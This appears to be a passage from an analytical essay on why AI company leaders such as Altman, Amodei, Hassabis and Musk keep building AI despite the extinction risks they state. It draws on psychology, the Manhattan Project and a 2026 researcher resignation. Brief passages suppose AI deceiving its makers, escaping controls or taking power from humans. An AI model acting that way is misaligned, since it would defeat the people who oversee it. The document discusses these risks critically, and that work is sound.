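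Some of these mechanisms have experimental support. In 1975 Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson asked students to punish other people's bad decisions with electric shocks, which were fake. The students chose stronger shocks when they thought the machine would average three people's choices than when they alone were responsible. They also did so after overhearing someone describe the recipients as animals. Thirty years later, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo surveyed 246 staff at three American prisons that carried out executions. The execution teams relied most on these justifications, and the staff who supported the families relied on them least. But a survey can't show whether the justifications made the work possible or came from doing it.

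A bigger limitation is that any of these excuses may be true. If a company's rivals are far less careful, saying so is a good argument. So finding such phrases in an executive's speeches doesn't show self-deception, and someone still has to check whether the argument holds. Blaming or dehumanising the victims is also harder for an executive whose own family would be among them.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton proposed a deeper division, which he called "doubling". For *The Nazi Doctors* (1986), he interviewed 29 people who had held senior roles in Nazi medicine and 80 former prisoners who had worked in the medical blocks at Auschwitz. He concluded that many of the camp's doctors had formed a second self, which sent prisoners to the gas chambers while the original self remained a healer and a loving father. The second self had its own conscience, which required loyalty and competent work.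 Lifton and Eric Markusen later applied the idea to people who designed nuclear weapons and planned their use.

Lifton's evidence comes largely from conversations, decades later, with men who had every reason to claim that part of them had stayed decent. Doubling is also hard to distinguish from the ordinary habit of behaving differently at work and at home. And the doctors were murdering people in front of them, whereas an AI executive imposes a risk of harm that may never happen. The idea that people can adopt a separate conscience at work might still apply to executives, who could feel guilty about missing a launch date but not about the risk the launch creates.

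The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests a simpler explanation, that people in AI have got used to the risk. Structural engineers generally aim for a chance of less than one in 100,000 that a bridge will fail seriously in 50 years, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit odds of catastrophe. It also suggests that many executives may accept the argument for extinction without feeling it, because they never picture their friends' children dead, and so talk about it without horror or grief. This is close to psychological compartmentalisation, but it is a guess by the companion's own account, and calm is weak evidence for it, since cancer doctors discuss death calmly every day and still act on what they know.

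### What secrecy did at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project made organisational compartmentalisation a policy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called it "the very heart of security" and wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women at control panels turned dials to keep needles within a set range. They didn't know they were separating uranium for a bomb, so they couldn't have objected to building one.

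The secrecy also created dangers. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge plant were storing uranium unsafely because nobody had told them how it could start a chain reaction. Oppenheimer sent Feynman from Los Alamos, where scientists understood the danger, to insist that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers there knew how the material behaved.

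But secrecy can't explain why the scientists who knew everything kept working. Oppenheimer got Groves to allow fairly open discussion within Los Alamos. A few physicists there had even worried about igniting the atmosphere, yet nearly all of the scientists stayed. By Feynman's account, some young technicians worked almost ten times as fast after he got permission to tell them what their calculations were for.

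The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on its bomb. The colleagues who stayed also understood the project as a whole. Rotblat later wrote that the reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work as predicted. Others thought it would save American lives, or feared for their careers.

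### Who owns the total risk

AI researchers know what they are building, and the danger is widely reported, but their companies divide up the responsibility for it. OpenAI's safety team in July 2017 consisted of Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join, according to an interview quoted in Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley told The New Yorker that he had presented executives with ways to avoid an arms race, including a coalition of AI labs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is only Hedley's account, but it shows how a company can employ someone to worry about the race while an executive keeps trying to win it.

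Companies also divide the risk by model and by type of danger. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, noted in a forum comment that the company had tested Claude Opus 4 against two thresholds before releasing it, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for AI's ability to do AI research. Both tests are useful, but a model can pass them without anyone estimating how much the whole series of models adds to the risk of extinction.

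Under the policy Anthropic had in 2025, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" formally had the final say on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. A chief executive can also ask to see almost anything in the company, unlike the women at Oak Ridge. Organisational compartmentalisation therefore better explains how junior employees keep working than how their bosses do.

Nobody has final authority over all the companies. If four companies each create an independent 5% risk of extinction, the combined risk is 18.5%, and a chief executive who finds 5% acceptable may never consider the combined risk.

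### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't dismiss it as fake. He also thought that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

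Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that racing would force it to cut corners. He also said that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Dissonance theory would predict this, because people find such work easier to live with when their rivals seem worse. It could also be an ordinary mistake by people in a real race. Coxon had no financial reason to talk up Anthropic, because he left two months before any of his equity there vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

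Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He did not resign, even though he also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people want) and was not clearly on track to get one.

Hubinger's belief that Anthropic "is trying its best" is the only thing in his reply that resembles a reason for staying. That is a reason to trust his colleagues' motives, but trying hard doesn't make it safe to continue without a plan. In the earlier forum comment, he called Anthropic "very good", warned readers that he worked there, and said that its founders had explicitly set out to make AI go well. In a 2023 essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*, he had argued that companies should commit in advance to stop if a model's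 capabilities outran its safeguards. He preferred this to demanding an immediate pause. Someone with that view has a reason to work where people write those commitments and test the models. But he wrote the comment and the essay before Coxon resigned, and in neither does he explain what would make him leave.

Hubinger's job gives him a stronger argument for staying. Coxon's research helped make models more capable, while Hubinger's is meant to make them safe. If Hubinger's work cut a 10% risk of extinction by one part in 10,000, it would save 80,000 lives on average. Safety research might also speed up the race by making AI easier to sell, which would weaken the argument. Still, two people who agree about the danger could reasonably make opposite choices, and neither would have to avoid thinking about it.

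Others have made the same choice as Hubinger. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that working at Anthropic might be the best way for him to help. Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, returned in the week of Coxon's resignation to join its board and safety committee, Axios reports. At the time, he was warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

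This argument is less helpful to a chief executive, who directs both the people making AI more capable and the people making it safer. Amodei said a few days later that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Coxon had suggested that the danger might call for a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wanted to slow down without halting. paddo concluded that the two men really disagreed about who should be in control. That is partly right, since Coxon thought a private company should not be making this decision. But Amodei could also accept Coxon's description of the danger and sincerely think that it would be worse without Anthropic.

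### The marketing explanation

Some people see no contradiction to explain, because they think the companies don't believe their own warnings. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, for either a blunder or "fear marketing". In this view, companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing, or win rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

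In October Alexander argued that all of these stories are clearly false. He pointed first to people with no AI product to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Some people have also given up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

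Alexander's second argument is that the leaders were worried before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a debate about the risk from superintelligence whose record runs to 62 pages. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and he didn't work in technology. Alexander also thinks the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", because a company that convinces the public its product could kill everyone invites a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

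The best reply accepts that the fear is sincere, but adds that a company could fear extinction and still prefer regulation that suits its business. Independent experts' fears make the warnings more credible, but they don't explain why a company repeats the warnings at a particular time or attaches them to a particular law. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, an existing proposal. But the draft would have overridden so much state law that he doubted it was better than passing nothing.

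The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that even in 2015, a talented executive could probably have raised tens of millions of dollars by telling worried funders that AI might end the world. This weakens Alexander's second argument as applied to anyone who was raising money then, though not as applied to Amodei in 2013.

Marketing may explain the timing of some warnings, but it is a poor explanation of the fear Coxon describes. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he says that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he has heard the same people express fear. If the warnings were marketing, these people should sound more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon is only one witness, but paddo notes that two Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate".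 Fortune also quotes Marks as saying that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction".

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most on what a leader would say in private, how they would react to bad news, and whether they would build superintelligence if no one else could, given their own estimate of the extinction risk.

| Explanation | Private estimate of the risk | If the estimate doubled | With the only button |
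|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the belief and the work apart | High, when asked | Carries on much as before | Refuses |
| Thinks the risk is low | Low | Carries on unless it is no longer low | Presses |
| Believes that taking part lowers the risk | High | Does more to lower it, or leaves | Refuses |
| Accepts the gamble knowingly | High | Carries on until it passes their limit | Presses |
| Talks up the danger for gain | Lower than in public | Says whatever pays | Probably presses |

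When leaders talk openly about extinction, it counts against simple denial, because people in denial don't volunteer that their work might kill everyone. It doesn't count against compartmentalisation, in which a person holds a belief but doesn't use it when making decisions. A leader who talks openly about extinction may also think it is possible but very unlikely.

A few people have said things that sound as if they knowingly accept the risk of extinction. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed us all, according to the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Sutton was questioning whether extinction would be a great loss, and someone who takes the gamble to reach utopia may believe it would be.

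At Anthropic, the public evidence best fits a belief that taking part lowers the risk. Coxon, who rejected that belief, attributed it to his former colleagues, writing that they thought nobody else would act responsibly and so "they must do it themselves". But dissonance could produce the same belief whether or not it was true. A leader may sincerely think that their company makes the world safer, but have come to think so because the alternative was to quit.

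One way to detect this is to check whether people's reasons for the work change while the work stays the same. According to the companion, AI researchers now defend their work by saying that China would otherwise get there first, but people didn't say this when OpenAI began. In 2015 Altman was worried about Google. The change looks like rationalisation, but China has also become a much stronger competitor since then, so a sincere person could have changed their reasons too.

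Compartmentalisation is hard to disprove, because a person who keeps the danger out of their decisions may be calm about it, frightened of it or silent about it. The best evidence against it would be a leader giving up something valuable because their estimate of the risk had gone up. Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run may be an example, though six weeks is short for a company whose head of alignment science thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years.

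## What each leader has said about the risk

Hubinger has given a figure for the chance of extinction, but Amodei, the head of his company, has not. Amodei's best-known estimate, 10–25%, covers a much wider range of disasters. Altman and Hassabis don't appear to have given a public figure. Musk has given several, some explicitly for the chance of annihilation.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, has collected dated quotations from all four leaders. It picks alarming ones, so the collection is a good guide to what the leaders have feared but doesn't show how often they have sounded optimistic.

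| Leader | Date | Event | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | October 2025 | Asked whether superintelligence is still the greatest threat to humanity | None ("Yes") | How likely the threat is |
| Amodei | October 2023 | Podcast | 10–25% | How many of the disasters would kill everyone |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Interview | 25% | What "really, really badly" means |
| Hassabis | May 2023 | Signed the statement on extinction | None | How large the risk is |
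| Musk | October 2024 | Investment summit in Riyadh | 10–20% | What "goes bad" means |
| Musk | March 2025 | Interview with Senator Ted Cruz | 10–20% within 5 to 10 years | Whether he would accept that risk |
| Zuckerberg | April 2024 | Interview | None | Anything more than a year away |
| Sutskever | May 2023 | Signed the statement on extinction | None | How large the risk is |

The 2023 statement is a poor guide to who is most worried, because someone could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. Musk, who gives higher estimates than most signatories, did not sign it.

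### Sam Altman

In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes both this and the next sentence, in which Altman said that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but were unlikely to kill every human the way a machine could. He was ranking threats by how bad they could get, so he could have called AI the greatest threat while thinking it fairly unlikely to kill anyone.

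A few months later Altman said that AI would "most likely, lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. (ControlAI dates this to July 2015 and Lovely to June.) He was almost certainly joking, though he had written seriously about the same danger that winter. Taken literally, the remark implies a probability above 50%, which is higher than any figure Musk has given.

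In January 2023 Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". That May he signed the statement on extinction, but he did not mention extinction when senators asked him under oath that month about his worst fears. In November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and predicted "the best world ever". His 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* named only one risk, the disruption of jobs. Lovely thinks Altman played down extinction as OpenAI came closer to making a profit.

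That is probably partly true, but the remarks are easier to reconcile than they look. "Lights out" was Altman's worst case and "the best world ever" was his forecast, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can believe both. In December 2024 he also said that AI of roughly human ability would arrive sooner than most people expected and matter much less. He placed many of the safety concerns later, in the long period between that point and superintelligence.

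Six months later he wrote that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". In October 2025, an interviewer asked whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind, and he said "Yes". If he had only wanted to protect the business, "no" would have been the better answer.

Altman says openly that his company is trying to build the thing he fears most. He hasn't said how likely he thinks the worst case is, or how much better the world would have to become to justify it. "The best world ever" could be only 1% better than today's. In September 2026, he called for AI development to be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). That doesn't set a limit either, because almost any speed could meet that description.

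Sworn testimony also counts against taking Altman at his word. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and others had enriched themselves by abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting...*).

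The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Murati was describing one conversation, and she now runs a competing company. Her evidence doesn't show what Altman thinks the risk of extinction is, but it is a reason not to rely only on what he says about it.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei was discussing extinction in public by July 2017, when he worked at OpenAI. ControlAI quotes him calling the fear that AI could destroy humanity the "extreme end" of worries about AI, and adding that he saw no reason in principle why it couldn't happen.

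On a podcast in October 2023, Amodei put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Lovely reproduces the whole answer, in which Amodei combines several dangers: a fault in the model itself, misuse by people or countries, conflict that AI provokes, and a society that can't cope. A war or a lasting dictatorship might count as such a catastrophe, though people would survive either.

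Journalists often miss this distinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* defines p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, and then gives Amodei's as 10–25%. It concludes that the makers of AI see perhaps a one in five chance that the technology "wipes away our species". Amodei had given his range for catastrophe, not specifically for extinction. If one in ten of those catastrophes would kill everyone, his range implies a 1–2.5% chance of extinction, and if half would, it implies 5–12.5%. None of his known public statements shows which is closer.

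A year later, in November 2024, an interviewer asked for his p(doom) and he replied, "I never liked those words." He wanted companies to measure risks as they came up, while disrupting the economic benefits as little as possible. He said then that slowing down was "the last thing" anyone wanted, but by September 2026 he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

The month before that interview, Amodei had published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay about how well AI could turn out. Lovely sees it partly as an attempt to shed a reputation as a doomer. It is one of the fullest accounts any of these leaders has given of AI's potential benefits. Amodei suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten, and that human lifespans might double.

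In Jones's model, a much larger risk is worth taking if AI lengthens lives than if it only makes people richer. Someone who believed Amodei's essay and accepted Jones's assumptions could therefore accept a very large risk without being unusually reckless. Amodei does not appear to have drawn that conclusion publicly.

In the spring of 2025 he said that almost every decision he made was "balanced on the edge of a knife". If his company built too fast, he said, humanity might lose control, and if it built too slowly, authoritarian countries could win. Pillay quotes this in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* as an example of a wider belief that any American slowdown would help China. The remark suggests that he was weighing two dangers, rather than a danger against a potential benefit.

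In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. That is the top of his earlier range, but it may not mean he had become more worried, because the wording is vaguer and he may have rounded. His statement in January 2026 that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 is clearer evidence of increased worry.

By November Amodei was arguing that good choices could make the risk very small. This is consistent with his 25% forecast, which has to include the bad choices that companies and governments will probably make. If he still held both views, most of the 25% would come from mistakes he thinks people could avoid. It would then be the wrong number to use for a button that only he could press, since he would presumably expect to take more care than the average company.

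### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis and his co-founders cared about who would control advanced AI long before they had serious competitors. When they were looking for a buyer for DeepMind, they insisted on a guarantee that an independent ethics board would oversee any human-level AI they built. Mark Zuckerberg balked at the condition, according to a passage Lovely quotes from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, and Google bought the company.

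His public warnings have been steady and rather general. In October 2023 he said the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, and warned against another slow international response. In February 2025 he called it "insane" to say there was nothing to worry about. The same month, Pillay reports, he said the people leading AI carried "probably too much" responsibility and that society needed to think about how to govern the technology. He has suggested international bodies modelled on the International Energy Agency and CERN, the European physics laboratory. In July 2026 he proposed a regulator run jointly by government and industry.

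Hassabis attaches no probability to any of this. ControlAI would have every reason to publish a high figure from him, but its collection contains none. That doesn't mean he thinks the risk is low. He may just think that a figure would sound more precise than anything he knows, as his colleague Lila Ibrahim suggested when she said that anything beyond "not zero" would be a guess. He compares AI's social impact to that of fire or electricity, which shows how large he thinks the change will be but not how much danger he thinks it would justify.

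Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, has been more open. In June 2011 he was asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he replied, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." That range is too wide to act on, and Legg may have changed his mind in the 15 years since. But his answer fits the button question because it is about extinction and assumes that human-level AI has arrived, which hardly any of the better-known estimates do.

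Hassabis's boss, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, said at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". In June, however, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". He added that he was optimistic because a high risk would bring all of humanity together to reduce it.

Pichai's argument has some appeal, since people do spend more on flood defences when the water is rising. But it depends on the danger becoming obvious while there is still time to act, which might not happen with an AI system that could deceive its makers. Each leader could also use the argument as an excuse to carry on and leave everyone else to respond.

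### Elon Musk

Musk has given more figures than the other three, and he has come closest to answering the button question.

In October 2014, Elon Musk guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and said there should perhaps be national or international oversight. By 2018 he was calling it "far more dangerous than nukes". At an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024, he gave a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad". He was raising billions for xAI at the time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad"*).

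In February 2025 Musk became more specific and more optimistic, putting a good outcome at about 80% with "only 20% chance of annihilation". Harris's story has the same split, but anyone might choose such round numbers, so the match doesn't establish that Musk is the co-founder in that story. A month later Ted Cruz asked Musk how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity, and Musk said 20%, or maybe 10%, within five to ten years. When Cruz repeated the figure in September 2026, TMZ put it in the headline of *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), although Musk had given the estimate 18 months earlier.

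Musk's figures are easier to compare with the button's odds than Amodei's are. His word "annihilation" is hard to read as anything milder than extinction. He also expects AI to exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by about 2030. Because he is so sure that superintelligence is coming, his estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years is nearly the same as his estimate of the chance of extinction if superintelligence arrives.

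In July 2025 Musk said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would still want to be there to see it (Hetzner 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). This doesn't show that he would accept the risk, because wanting to see an outcome is different from being willing to cause it.

### Musk's rocket

A year later, Musk gave a 90-minute interview at a Tesla factory in Texas to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, which published the recording on 23 July 2026. He said that within ten years "anyone can have anything they think of" and money would no longer matter. He also predicted that by then humans would not be in charge, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (2026) reports.

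Beddoes asked Musk whether he still saw a 10–20% chance that killer robots would end humanity. He said the risk wasn't zero but neither repeated nor withdrew the figure. When she pressed him, he said that everyone dies in the long run and the universe will probably end in a cold grey soup, so what matters is the journey. She then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10–20% chance of blowing up and killing him, and he said yes. 赵's *马斯克最新访谈* includes a Chinese transcript of the exchange.

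Musk seems to have come closer than any other named leader to saying "I would press". But a rocket kills only the people aboard, who have chosen to fly. He was also talking about a technology that he thinks nobody can stop, so he hardly addressed whether to build it.

Another remark in the interview is stronger evidence than the one about the rocket, though it has attracted less attention. In 赵's translation, Musk says he sometimes thinks that people shouldn't necessarily press a stop button even if they had one, because the most likely result of AI is a huge benefit for everyone. He can't be using the race as an excuse here, because he is imagining that AI could be stopped. He hesitates to stop it even though he had put the risk of annihilation at 10–20% the year before.

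Musk's remark still doesn't answer the button question. He was speculating aloud, he stated no odds, and someone could refuse to stop AI because they hope for a safer version later. His reason is also weak. A good result is the most likely outcome whenever the chance of a bad one is below 50%, so the same argument would apply to a 45% chance of extinction. Under the break-even formula, success would have to make the world about 82% better to justify that risk, and Musk would need to argue for that separately.

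### Joining what he couldn't stop

Musk also told Beddoes how he came to build AI. He said he had helped start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, but doing so had sped up AI, which he had never intended. He concluded that he could either be sad about it or join in. According to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), his position is that superintelligence is inevitable, so "we might as well enjoy the ride".

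He said much the same to his biographer Walter Isaacson on a podcast released on 20 October 2026. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation, he says that the existential threat remains and that he has never denied it. But he argues that no individual can halt a worldwide race, so a person can only watch or take part, and those who take part may be able to correct its course.

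Musk's public estimate of the risk was the same in 2025 as in 2024, and he has never publicly lowered it to a negligible level. In 2023 he signed the letter asking for a pause, but by 2026 he had come to think that stopping AI was impossible. If he builds AI for that reason, his work at xAI is little evidence of whether he would press the button if it were the only one. The belief that AI can't be stopped could also be convenient for someone who had already founded an AI company.

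At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in September 2026, Musk ridiculed OpenAI and Anthropic for telling people there was a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then asking investors how many shares they would like (澎湃新闻, *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾*, 2026). The criticism is fair, but Musk himself had given a figure of 10–20% in Riyadh while he was raising money.

According to the same report, Musk clarified that by "Dario is right" he meant he agreed with Amodei that AI was seriously dangerous, but not with all of Amodei's plan for slowing down. Musk would rather have competing companies test one another's models before release, because a rival would be happy to report a problem. This would reduce the risk somewhat, but it wouldn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

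When someone at the summit raised the fear that AI would end humanity, Elon Musk joked that he didn't want to disappoint anyone, but we are all going to die one day anyway (Topçu, 2026, *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zeka" açıklaması*). It was the second time in two months that he had answered a question about human extinction by saying that individuals die. Bostrom's surgery argument also starts from the fact that everyone dies, but Musk was joking.

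### When the loss counts for less

Musk's quarrel with Larry Page is the best-known sign that leaders may differ in their values as well as in how much risk they would accept. According to Lovely, several independent sources say Page has privately dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Page reportedly sees superintelligent AI as "just the next step in evolution". These are other people's accounts of private conversations, and Musk, who has often told the story, was arguing against Page.

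If the accounts are accurate, Page would give a different value to one of the outcomes. The break-even formula counts extinction as 0. Suppose instead that someone thinks a world of machines without humans would be worth v, where today's world is worth 1. The highest acceptable chance of extinction then becomes:

p = G / (1 + G − v)

If success would make the world 25% better, someone who gives the machine world no value should accept at most a 20% chance of extinction. The limit rises to 33% for someone who thinks the machine world would be half as good as today's, and to 56% for someone who thinks it would be 80% as good. Anyone who thinks it would be at least as good as ours should press whatever the odds. All of these people could estimate the risk the same way and dislike gambling equally.

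A few people in the industry defend this view under their own names. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, wrote in June 2025 that replacement by AIs would be bad for existing people but "would not be a total moral catastrophe". He said moral value would "switch substrate, not vanish". The argument depends on the machines having lives that matter, which nobody has established. It also depends on the value of those lives making up for the killing of eight billion people, an idea that many who care a great deal about future minds would reject.

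None of the four main leaders has publicly taken Page's side. Musk told The Economist that his mission had always been to preserve human consciousness and carry it into the far future, and that Mars was only a means of doing so. But his predictions have moved towards Page's. He told Isaacson that superintelligent AI would treat people rather like people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, keeping its distance and watching them. He thinks an AI that cares about truth and is curious about the universe would want to keep humanity around because humanity is interesting. People in that future would have lost control but survived, so Musk can expect humans to lose control without thinking extinction is likely.

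### Sutskever and Zuckerberg

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence Inc., said in 2019 that AI wouldn't hate humans or want to harm them, but that it would be "too powerful", and that a good analogy was how humans treat animals. People have built reserves for a few species and wiped out many others without meaning to. Sutskever signed the 2023 statement and doesn't appear to have published a figure for the risk. His company's name suggests that he thinks the danger is real and that a careful builder can overcome it, which is close to Amodei's position.

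Zuckerberg has been the least worried of the group. *Genius Makers* describes a dinner at his Palo Alto home where he and several Facebook researchers tried to persuade Musk that AI was nowhere near superintelligence. Musk replied that AI was improving so quickly that it could become dangerous before anyone noticed. In 2016 Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. He compared them to worrying about plane crashes in the 1800s, and said that if people had put safety first, nobody would have built a plane. His argument is a good defence of technologies whose early accidents are small enough to learn from.

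Zuckerberg was more careful in April 2024, saying only that nothing the field would produce in the next year was likely to pose an existential risk. In January 2025 he argued that the way to stop AI getting out of control was to spread it widely, so that no single company or government controlled it alone. In the race model, adding competitors usually makes disaster more likely, but that model is about who builds superintelligence first, while Zuckerberg was concerned about what happens if only one party has it. Nothing he has said suggests that he would knowingly accept a large chance of extinction, though he might press the button because he thought the stated odds were wrong.

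### From estimates to appetite

The leader who gives the highest estimate of the risk may be the most cautious. Suppose one leader thinks the chance of extinction is 20% and would accept at most 1%, while another thinks it is 0.5% and would accept up to 5%. Only the second would go ahead, despite sounding more reassuring in interviews.

For the same reason, leaders who name no figure deserve as much scrutiny as those who do. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Pillay it was odd for leaders to think AI brilliant enough to solve the world's problems but not to escape their controls. A leader who promises an enormous benefit and a tiny risk needs to explain why the abilities that produce the benefit would not also make the risk large.

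Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, has come closer than the others to stating a limit on acceptable risk. In April 2024 he said that until people could "prove unequivocally" that AI was safe, "we shouldn't be inventing it". Taken literally, that limit is almost zero, though Microsoft has kept developing AI without such proof. Musk is at the other end, since he would board the rocket and might not press the stop button. Amodei seems to be somewhere between them, because he treats delay as dangerous too but has asked for more of it. There isn't enough evidence to place Altman or Hassabis with any confidence.

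Even that ordering is uncertain, because the three men were answering different questions. It could also reflect personality more than policy. Musk jokes about death and Amodei writes long essays, but neither habit shows what they would do if a reliable estimate put the chance of extinction at 5%.

Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has invested in AI companies, said in May 2023 that he had not met anyone working in the labs who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1%. If the people he had met were typical, those building AI thought they were running a risk more than 3,000 times the limit that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton. But Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so worried people may have been more likely to talk to him.

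Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, knows several of the leaders. On the podcast One Decision in July 2025, he said that many people at big companies were playing down the risk in public, but he singled out Hassabis as someone who really understood it and wanted to do something about it. His opinion is informed, but he worked at Google for a decade and probably knows its people best. He was also judging who takes the risk seriously, and a person who does may still decide to accept it.

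In June 2024, Hinton said that he thought the existential risk was above 50% but avoided saying so because other people thought it was lower. If the heads of AI companies adjust their answers in the same way, they may partly be copying one another when they give figures of 10% or 20%.

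## Whether founders take more risk than other people

No researcher appears to have given the heads of frontier AI companies a laboratory test of risk-taking, and they are unlikely to take one. But economists have tested other founders and chief executives, and the results give some idea of whether people who start and run companies are unusually willing to take risks.

Someone might take a gamble that others refuse because they mind risk less, because they fear losses less, or because they think the odds are better than they are. Economists call a person risk-averse if they prefer a certain €50 to a 50% chance of €100, even though neither option can leave them poorer. Someone is loss-averse if losing €50 would hurt them more than winning €50 would please them, which matters only when a gamble can leave them worse off.

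Anyone who believes the button's stated odds knows the risk of pressing it. A leader who would refuse to press it might still run the same risk at work without realising it, because they underestimate the odds.

### Dutch entrepreneurs

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016) compared 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 other employees in the Netherlands. It also compared participants' ratings of their own willingness to take risks with the choices they made when they could win or lose money.

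In the risk test, participants chose ten times between a 50% chance of €300 and a guaranteed sum, which rose from €25 to €250. In the loss test, they could accept or refuse a bet with an even chance of winning €6 or losing an amount that ranged from €1 to €10. A third test measured dislike of unknown odds, using boxes of coloured balls like Ellsberg's.

| Measure | Entrepreneurs | Managers | Employees |
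|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating of willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Safe choices in the risk test (out of 10) | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Safe choices in the loss test (out of 10) | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Choices of the box with known odds (out of 10) | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

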